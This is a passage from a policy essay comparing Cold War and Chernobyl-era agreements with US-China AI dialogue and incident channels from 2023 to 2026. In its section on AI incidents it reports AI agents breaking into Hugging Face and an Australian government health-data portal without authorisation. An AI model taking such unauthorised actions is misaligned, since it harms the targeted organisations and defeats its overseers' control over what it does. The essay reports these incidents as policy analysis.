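- institutions that can coordinate a response already exist

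Elsewhere they add two conditions, an authority that can act quickly and incentives that last after the alarm has passed. The comparison has more conditions than cases, so it cannot show which conditions matter most.

Their main proposal is to write agreements in advance. An "off-the-shelf" treaty would have a fixed core and separate modules that negotiators could choose to fit the crisis. Breaching an agreed "red line", such as using AI to design a biological weapon, would activate a protocol already in place. AI safety institutes would have a formal role in emergencies, governments would define in advance what triggers their emergency powers, and developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems.

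Wilkinson and colleagues point to the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits HFCs, a group of coolants. The United States had a draft ready years before governments agreed on the amendment. The case shows that having a draft can save time, but it does not show that a crisis makes governments willing to sign one, because no sudden disaster produced the agreement.

Another difficulty with the proposal is that Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree on the main obligations while drafting, yet their paper starts from the premise that states can't agree on obligations. The history of the hotline suggests a way around this.

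### Cuba and the hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The two governments had no fast way to communicate. Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that some messages took many hours, and that at one point Kennedy had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

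The idea of a direct link predated the crisis, and Miller traces an unsuccessful proposal to 1958. The history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) shows that each government had asked for better communication between leaders in the months before the crisis. The Americans included a request for this in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviets added one to theirs in July. But the Soviet proposal was inseparable from the rest of their disarmament plan, which the Americans did not accept.

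Before the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments had each drafted a version of a direct communications link without the other's agreement. On 12 December 1962, after the crisis, American negotiators presented the link as something the two sides could agree on separately. Moscow accepted on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August. The earlier drafts were enough preparation, and Washington and Beijing could each draft their own proposals for AI now.

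The terms required little of either side. A telegraph line ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government maintained its end and promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to reveal anything about its weapons.

The American negotiators also argued that there was no need to list every situation in which a leader might use the link. A separate agreement on nuclear accidents specified some of them, but not until 1971. An AI incident channel could likewise open before there is a complete definition of an incident. It would eventually need one so that companies know what to report.

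The hotline did not guarantee calm. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the American and Soviet governments exchanged twenty messages over it. Some helped to arrange a ceasefire, but in another the Soviet premier warned of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe", and President Johnson moved a fleet towards Syria.

Washington and Moscow would probably have set up a hotline eventually, because both wanted one and it was cheap. The Cuban missile crisis led them to set it up sooner and to separate it from a stalled disarmament plan.

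### The test ban

The missile crisis had a less direct effect on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiations had begun in 1955, and the main dispute was over underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) shows that much of the preparation was complete before the crisis. On 27 August 1962, the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other exempting underground tests, but Moscow rejected both.

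After the crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, which LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025) calls a political concession. Khrushchev claimed he was responding to a figure that an American negotiator had mentioned, but the negotiator denied mentioning it. The Americans asked for eight to ten inspections. Kennedy privately authorised a settlement at five, but the Soviets would not go above three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have "discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The crisis had made both leaders want a complete ban more, but it had not made it any easier to verify one without exposing secrets.

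Khrushchev kept rejecting the limited version until late spring 1963. Burr and Montford attribute the breakthrough to secret messages between Khrushchev, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and to a speech on 10 June in which Kennedy called for an easing of Cold War tensions. Kennedy also hoped a treaty would put pressure on China's nuclear programme, and his negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and produced a treaty within ten days, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The limited ban needed no inspectors because each side could detect forbidden tests from outside the other's territory.

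Reaching agreement quickly meant accepting a more limited treaty. America's military chiefs accepted it on conditions that included continued testing, and underground tests became routine. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964.

A limited test ban might well have come without the missile crisis. Public fear of radioactive fallout, worry about the spread of nuclear weapons, and the draft treaty all predated the crisis, and Macmillan and Kennedy were already pursuing a ban. But a delay of a year or two could have prevented it, since Kennedy died in November 1963 and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964.

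### Chernobyl

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government tried to conceal the accident. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident under Swedish pressure. Fallout spread across much of Europe.

The Soviet Union championed new rules, although it could have treated the calls for them as an accusation. On 5 May the leaders of seven Western economies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, used a television address to propose an international warning system, which suited his new policy of openness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), headed by Hans Blix, could draft the rules, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

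In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In the following years the IAEA strengthened its safety reviews and published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help. After Chernobyl, experts used the guidelines as a starting point for two treaties, which governments adopted on 26 September 1986. The first requires a state to warn others of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The second sets out how states request and provide help.

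These conventions probably owe more to a crisis than the hotline does. Before the crisis, governments had the guidelines for more than a year but left them voluntary. But they agreed to the conventions quickly partly because these dealt with what happens after an accident, whereas a treaty on how safely states must run their reactors took until 1994. The duty to report also left out nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would voluntarily report accidents involving them.

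The United States and China both joined the notification convention, so they have already accepted this division between civilian and military accidents, and an AI agreement could copy it. Detecting accidents would be harder with AI. Radiation revealed the Soviet accident within two days, but a government might be able to hide a serious AI failure in one of its laboratories. AI also has no real equivalent of the IAEA. Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency teams from allied countries' safety institutes as the most practical start, but those teams would leave out China, whereas the IAEA included the Soviet Union.

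### Which shocks help

The record only partly supports the expectation that hazard shocks, which come from the technology under discussion, help talks and that geopolitical shocks hurt them.

| Shock | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout from a US test reaches a Japanese fishing boat, 1954 | Hazard | Public pressure; a limited test ban nine years later |
| U-2 shot down, 1960 | Geopolitical | Hopes of a test-ban deal at the Paris summit ended |
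| Berlin crisis, 1961 | Geopolitical | A pause in nuclear tests of almost three years collapsed |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Geopolitical | Hotline agreement in eight months, limited test ban in nine |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Hazard | Voluntary reviews and guidelines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Hazard | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima reactor disaster, 2011 | Hazard | A non-binding action plan |
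| COVID-19, from 2019 | Hazard | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

Three of the geopolitical shocks hit the same test-ban negotiations, which makes them easier to compare. In 1960 the Soviet Union caught the United States spying and demanded that it condemn its own actions. In 1961 the two sides were still in dispute over Berlin when Moscow resumed testing. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both leaders came close to a war that neither wanted, and both saw that slow communication made it more likely. Neither was waiting for an apology afterward, and both had made concessions. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

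A confrontation over Taiwan could therefore help AI talks, but only if it frightened both governments and then ended on terms that both could accept. It would probably stop the talks while it lasted. Burr and Montford note that the Cuban crisis prevented new test-ban initiatives until it was over.

Hazard shocks had little effect when other countries could treat the danger as someone else's problem. The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation and caused no harm abroad, so foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants. COVID-19 harmed every country, but the United States and China argued over where the virus came from. Already having an institution was not enough. Members of the World Health Organization took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement and left the rules on sharing samples of new pathogens unfinished.

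An AI disaster could easily resemble COVID-19 more than Chernobyl. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, investigators would have to find out whether the model had malfunctioned, a criminal had misused it or a government had ordered the attack. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations and public attribution, and cite a cyberattack that Britain and the EU together blamed on Russia. But if an American-led group blamed China, or a Chinese-led group blamed the United States, the result would probably be the same kind of quarrel as over COVID-19. Both governments would find an investigation more credible if experts from both countries had examined the evidence.

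These cases are also subject to selection bias, in the opposite direction from histories of failed talks. People remember Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis as warnings partly because agreements followed. Nobody keeps a list of the accidents and near-misses that briefly frightened officials but changed nothing.

### The danger of waiting

Relying on a crisis to produce an agreement means that people have to suffer the crisis first. The first serious AI disaster might be too large to recover from, or might start a war before anyone could negotiate. It could also lead to hasty rules and to emergency powers that governments are slow to give up. And if officials believe that agreement is impossible until there is a disaster, they have an excuse not to negotiate before then.

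Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they don't regard crises as desirable and would prefer states to agree beforehand. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and argue that preparation makes a good response more likely but doesn't guarantee one. This answers the charge that they are hoping for a disaster, but it is a weaker answer to the fear that the first disaster will be too severe, since their own scenarios include losing control of an AI system. An unsigned treaty could not limit the damage from such an event, though shutdown mechanisms and trained emergency teams could.

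Lasting rules have sometimes come from foresight alone. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, and neither treaty needed a disaster in Antarctica or in space. However, the two countries had no nuclear weapons in either place to give up, so restraint was easier for them than it would be for countries whose companies already depend on frontier AI.

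## The record of official US-China AI talks, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents reported some understanding about AI after five of their meetings. But there is public evidence of only two working sessions between their officials in that period, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026.

### Woodside and Geneva

On 15 November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks about the risks of advanced AI. Four weeks earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on chip sales to China. The two leaders also reopened military channels that Beijing had closed over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so the AI talks began as part of a wider effort to repair relations.

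The Geneva session went ahead on 14 May 2024, although Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods the same day. It achieved little because the delegations wanted to discuss different things. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Neither delegation was well placed to give the other what it wanted, because experts on testing models do not decide chip policy and diplomats can say little about how to test a model for help with biological weapons.

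Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, describes the meeting from the American side. So does the former official Chris McGuire, whose similar account appears in the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026). The contrast they draw may be less sharp than it seems, since officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation. Governments also normally send diplomats to a first meeting, and China had an obvious interest in bringing up controls aimed at its AI industry. The meeting ended without a date for a second one.

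### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only limit on the use of AI that appears in written statements from both governments.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter about AI safety in China, attributes the statement to the Geneva meeting. The meeting may have helped, but the United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge in 2022 and had urged China and Russia to follow. The pledge was also easy to make, since neither government had to disclose anything.

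It also left the hard cases open. For example, a program that sorts radar warnings can determine what a general believes is happening when deciding whether to launch a missile. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted in the newsletter, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines.

Less than three weeks after Lima, the Biden administration widened its chip controls and Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government withdrew the Lima pledge. But the pledge had created no meetings or inspections for them to suspend, so its survival is weak evidence about whether a working dialogue would have lasted.

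### Why the talks stopped for two years

US and Chinese officials held no known session on AI between May 2024 and September 2026, a gap of 28 months. Geopolitical shocks, a new American administration and a lack of interest could each explain the gap, and the order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

China suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 because of a dispute over Taiwan, but Biden and Xi still agreed on the Lima statement four months later. In 2025 the two countries fought a trade war in which tariffs on both sides passed 100 percent, and their trade negotiators held five rounds of talks that year. Since officials could meet about tariffs during the trade war, they could also have met about AI if both governments had made it a priority.

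The change of administration explains more of the gap, but not its beginning. Biden's officials stayed in office for eight months after Geneva and discussed a second round with Beijing, but it never took place. Trump's team then showed little interest in AI safety talks for most of its first year.

Interest was stronger in China, at least among people close to the government. Xi named AI as a possible field of cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the official dialogue to resume, and the next month the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. However, scholars and retired officials do not set a Chinese delegation's agenda, which was about chips in Geneva.

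Each side's lack of interest in what the other wanted to discuss, made worse by the change of administration, fits the record of AI talks better than shocks do. The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea is a rough test of this. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China promised to lift mineral export controls and end its retaliation against American chip companies. If shocks had been the main obstacle, AI talks should have been possible once the truce began, but the leaders took another six months to agree to hold any. Shocks still mattered because they gave officials more urgent things to discuss.

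### An agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish a dialogue between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements.

The two sides described the subject of the talks differently. Bessent said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more. Trump was vaguer than either. When reporters asked what guardrails he had discussed, he mentioned the ones "we talk about all the time", and when they asked if the risks were biological, nuclear or cyber, he answered "Could be, yeah".

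Bessent expected the first talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks. Trade tensions may explain part of the delay. In a July video call with Bessent, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, complained about new American trade curbs, according to a report from that month linked in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He would also lead the AI talks.

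### New York and Washington

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met He in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were due to begin talks in Washington. They spent the day on trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in its last sentence that the teams held dialogues on AI, but gives no details. Bessent called the meeting very successful, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

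China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The other subjects it listed were tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the truce. The brief account of the AI talks does not show how long they lasted or whether any technical experts took part.

At the Washington summit that week, the US and China turned the promise of talks into two arrangements. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes the American description of them: a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", Trump's abbreviation for superintelligence, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes the same arrangements in *Urgent* (2026) but calls the technology AI, although the White House claimed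 that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

The announcements also differed slightly on timing. The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November, while Xinhua said the next round would be in November. Both governments used the word "next", so they seem to have counted the New York session as the first round.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. Analysts told CBS that the summit produced no major breakthrough but that its working groups could keep disputes from growing. That benefit depended on the groups meeting.

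### The chip rule of 16 November

November 2026 is the closest thing so far to a test of whether these arrangements can survive a shock. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, which strengthened Americans who wanted tougher measures against Beijing.

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Controls on selling chips to China had left Chinese companies able to rent the same chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports these estimates and adds that the rule's effect will depend on how strictly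 Washington enforces it.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, saying the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. Beijing could easily have retaliated without announcing anything new. As part of the 2025 truce, it had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November, and the ban would return if the suspension was not extended.

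They extended the suspension on 24 November, three days early. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit. By then Nvidia had brought Huang back as chief executive under pressure from Trump. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang returned but might have chosen the date to send Trump a message.

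Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was preserving the truce and keeping the AI dispute from spreading to other issues, while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. The extension runs only to 10 January 2027, so Beijing gave up none of its leverage. Most of the truce expires the same day, including its tariff relief and its pause on other Chinese mineral controls.

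### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the rule came out. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account said the two countries would write an action plan for their relationship and cooperate more on AI. NDTV reported that, a day later, the US government had not yet published its own account.

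Describing the outcome, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimal limits on the technology. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reported that he told Fox News the two countries would work together on sensible rules.

Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

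| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warning of accidents | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Human control, November | Humans involved in any military decision; no autonomous AI in major military actions (Bessent, in an interview) | AI always under human control (Xi, in the official account) |

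Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's because it covers civilian AI, but it does not mention the military. Bessent gave two versions of his rule. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, the rule applies to the launch of a "major military operation", as The Straits Times quoted him. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

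According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA he worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands. The understanding might not prevent this, because an officer who approves a computer's suggestion in two seconds is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

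Accounts of what else the leaders discussed also differ slightly. Trump said they had spent little time on Nvidia and Huang. Bessent said Huang had not come up, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). This discrepancy is a reason for caution about an agreement on military AI for which Bessent is the only source.

### The missing round

By early December, no public report had shown that the AI round due in November took place. Bessent had raised expectations for it in a speech on 10 November, saying that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A week later, the day after the chip rule, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Nobody had said who would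 staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Party officials, business people and scholars from both countries held a "political dialogue" in Beijing on 12 November. This could be mistaken for the missing round, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) does not mention AI. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and their governments may regard that as the November round. If so, it was a limited one, because the officials UDN lists as present work mainly on trade, finance, foreign policy or party affairs, not AI.

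The chip rule may have delayed the round, but there is little sign that Beijing cancelled it in protest. China announced it when it suspended talks after Pelosi's visit and over arms sales to Taiwan, because a protest works only if the other side notices. It made no such announcement in November. Slow preparation is at least as likely an explanation, since the first session also came more than two months later than Bessent had predicted. Officials may also have met privately.

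Experts interviewed by VOA before the summit thought it would count as a success if the two sides exchanged even some information about recent incidents, safety practices and how each saw the risks. Neither government has published anything showing that this happened.

The next opportunity is a meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in December. More disputes are likely before the truce expires in January. An investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, which Greer expects to finish by the end of the year, could lead to new tariffs on Chinese goods. Washington proposed tariffs on European goods on the same grounds in late November, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*. Congress is considering a bill that could stop foreign companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, from supplying and servicing equipment in China.

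### The price of a trade channel

Putting the AI talks inside the trade consultations tied them to an existing series of meetings. The New York meeting was the eighth round of that series, which had survived the trade war of 2025. Both governments also have something to lose if the series ends, such as tariff cuts for China and farm sales for the United States. The Geneva meeting was not tied to a series like this, and no second meeting followed it.

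One drawback of the arrangement is that AI shares a short agenda with disputes about tariffs and soybeans, which have deadlines and powerful lobbies behind them. By 19 November, the Board of Trade that the two governments set up after the May summit had held its first meeting by video, and a working group on agriculture was preparing to meet. Neither government had announced a similar group for AI.

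Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging concessions, so they may be drawn to a deal in which Washington relaxes its chip controls and Beijing promises stronger safety measures. Singer thinks the United States should reject such a deal. The safety promise would also be fragile, because Beijing would have reason to withdraw it whenever Washington tightened the controls again.

Finally, the trade channel exposes the AI talks to trade retaliation. The Chinese ministry that announced the first AI session in September threatened countermeasures in November. Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that dedicated technical staff could run the incident channel from existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They could keep working when trade ministers were not speaking, and still draw political support from the trade channel in calmer periods.

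### Two presidents and their agencies

The rapport between Trump and Xi seems to have helped the summit survive the chip rule. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, according to The Straits Times. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wu Xinbo, also of Fudan University, told Global Times that Trump's approach to China had not changed even after his party's election losses.

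The drawback is Trump's political position. He has two years left in office, and a new Congress begins work in January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling a push for stricter controls on advanced chips. Xi has a domestic reason to want calm, since a Communist Party congress in 2027 is likely to give him a fourth term while he continues to purge senior officials, but that reason will weaken after the congress. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but doubted that summits would change Washington's decision to compete.

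A warm relationship between the two presidents also does little to settle technical details. They can agree within an hour that AI needs limits, but they cannot work out in that time when a company must report that its agent has entered a foreign network. Trump's enthusiasm for limits also varies. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

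Chinese officials could forgive the chip rule more easily because they did not see it as purely Trump's decision. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. By the Bayesian reasoning in Kydd and Walter's trust model, a hostile act reduces trust in a leader less if his rival thinks he did not fully control it. Trump's support for Huang, who favours selling advanced chips to China, made it easier to believe that the rule was not purely Trump's decision.

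It may not be correct, though. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department issued the rule with drafting help from the Treasury and the State Department, and the heads of all three sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. Bessent had earlier described differences with Lutnick over chips, but after the summit he said they were all committed to following the president's instructions. If Beijing believes him, it has to see the rule as Trump's own policy.

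Chinese officials may have chosen this reading partly because it let them object to the rule without retaliating against the president they wanted to work with. The excuse will be harder to use a second time, because another rule would suggest that Trump either approves of the curbs or cannot stop them. If he cannot stop them, Beijing would also have to doubt whether he could keep a promise on AI.

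### Did AI incidents bring the governments together?

In the weeks before the 2026 Beijing summit, Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm by showing how well AI could find flaws in software. The US and Chinese leaders then agreed to hold a dialogue. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. After this second alarm, the leaders agreed to open an incident channel.

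There is some evidence besides the timing. Singer argued just before the Beijing summit that models like Mythos gave the two governments a shared problem, since Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and people could misuse either country's models anywhere. A Chinese think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, cited Mythos that week in an essay on why the two countries needed to manage AI risks together. The agent incidents also gave negotiators a concrete example. Triolo thinks an agent entering websites or other online systems in either country without authorisation is a likely trigger for a warning.

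In May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, the Chinese scholars Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong both called for a way to communicate about AI incidents. The summer's events may therefore have hastened an existing proposal for an incident channel, as the Cuban missile crisis hastened existing proposals for the hotline.

The incidents have also strengthened the case for competition. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best protection against foreign AI was for American laboratories to keep their "substantial lead", and he called those laboratories "our shield". He said attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models. An official with this view can support both an incident channel and tighter chip controls, because he sees both as ways to reduce the danger.

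The incidents also have not yet hurt both countries in the way that Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis must before it produces lasting rules. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal came from an American company, and neither target was Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accident that shuts down a hospital, which would test the channel far more severely. The government whose company caused the accident would have to admit responsibility quickly, and the other government would have to believe that it was an accident.

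### The dispute over whether to talk

American sceptics fear that Beijing will use talks to gain time. McGuire argues that the Chinese government worries mainly about falling further behind in AI, and much less about terrorists with dangerous models. On this view, Chinese negotiators will use a safety dialogue to seek relief from chip controls and to study American methods. He still supports some contact. In the title of his article, written before the Beijing summit, he recommends "targeted dialogue, maximum pressure".

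Talks gain time only if Washington refrains from tightening its controls while they continue. In November it tightened them three days before a summit. One case is not conclusive, because Washington may normally be reluctant to do this and may have acted because of the Nvidia scandal and the election. It also still licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, although Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few.

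Singer would protect against this risk by limiting what the two sides discuss. They could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem, but would not share the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also believes China has changed since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. China therefore now has people who could hold the technical conversation that failed in 2024, although one laboratory's work does not show what the government's priorities are.

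Chinese sceptics fear the opposite, that Washington will use safety to contain China. Cai, who works on AI governance at Fudan University, supports talks but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States alone had written. She also warns against treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security threats. American officials have given sceptics evidence for their fear. In May Bessent said the United States could discuss AI safety with China "because we are in the lead". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to talk only while it is ahead.

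The fairest answer to Cai's concern is a rule that binds both countries equally, and a channel for reporting incidents comes close. American companies built the agents in the best-known incidents of 2026, so if both governments had reported honestly, Washington would so far have admitted to more incidents than Beijing. Joint rules on which models are too dangerous to release would be harder to make fair, since the country with stronger models could choose thresholds that suited it.

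Some doubters think the talks will achieve nothing. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy compares them to years of discussion about behaviour in cyberspace, which gave governments a common vocabulary but no common limits. The former officials in Kimmel's poll were similarly pessimistic about most topics. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues, however, that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who took part in the same debate, thinks talking about risks is the most realistic way to start.

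Sisson and Bresnick have the better argument about the burden of talks, because a few meetings of experts commit neither government to much. Their case weakens each time a scheduled meeting passes without expert talks. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a good first subject for a working session. Its main details are already public, so American officials could discuss it without revealing many secrets, and Chinese officials could explain what they would have wanted to know if the target had been in China.

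## Summits, safety institutes and unofficial dialogues

American and Chinese officials held no known session on AI for 28 months after May 2024, but people from both countries kept discussing it at world summits, at the United Nations and in private meetings in third countries. If these channels withstand shocks better than official bilateral talks, the two governments could rely on them while relations are bad.

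### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China. Both countries still attended and joined 26 others and the European Union in signing a declaration that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Rivals can meet more easily at a summit like this than bilaterally, because neither has to invite the other.

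The Bletchley summit was supposed to start a scientific report on the risks, a place for companies to present their safety plans, and cooperation across geopolitical divides, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, continued this work. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks, and others joined later. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories kept the promise, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

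When France hosted the summit in Paris in February 2025, it renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it to promote investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes how the organisers relegated the new safety report to a back room, while researchers and companies presented their work on security threats in hotels around the city. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". The Times reported that Washington had insisted on a final statement that did not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. China signed the statement, but the United States still refused. Britain also refused, complaining that the text was vague on global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security.

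The summit changed because France wanted investment and the United States had a new president, not because of a crisis between Washington and Beijing. Although Trump had put a new tariff on Chinese goods the week before, China still sent a vice-premier. In the simulated AI races, too, American elections often ended earlier commitments.

More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration was non-binding and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a separate event that safety campaigners held alongside the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against bringing safety back into the main summit. He wanted a separate process limited to the most advanced models, which Washington might accept more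 easily because it would not require regulation of the whole economy. But leaders who attend summits may ignore a specialist process.

The scientific report commissioned by the countries at Bletchley has lasted better than the summits' focus on safety. A new edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) nominated advisers, but the experts who wrote the report had full control of its content. Unlike a summit declaration, it therefore did not require governments to agree on the wording. It still depends on the British government, whose AI institute provides its secretariat.

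### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate summit series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries supported its first text, a general call for responsible use. The second meeting, in Seoul, produced a more practical "blueprint", which the United States endorsed and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

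| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
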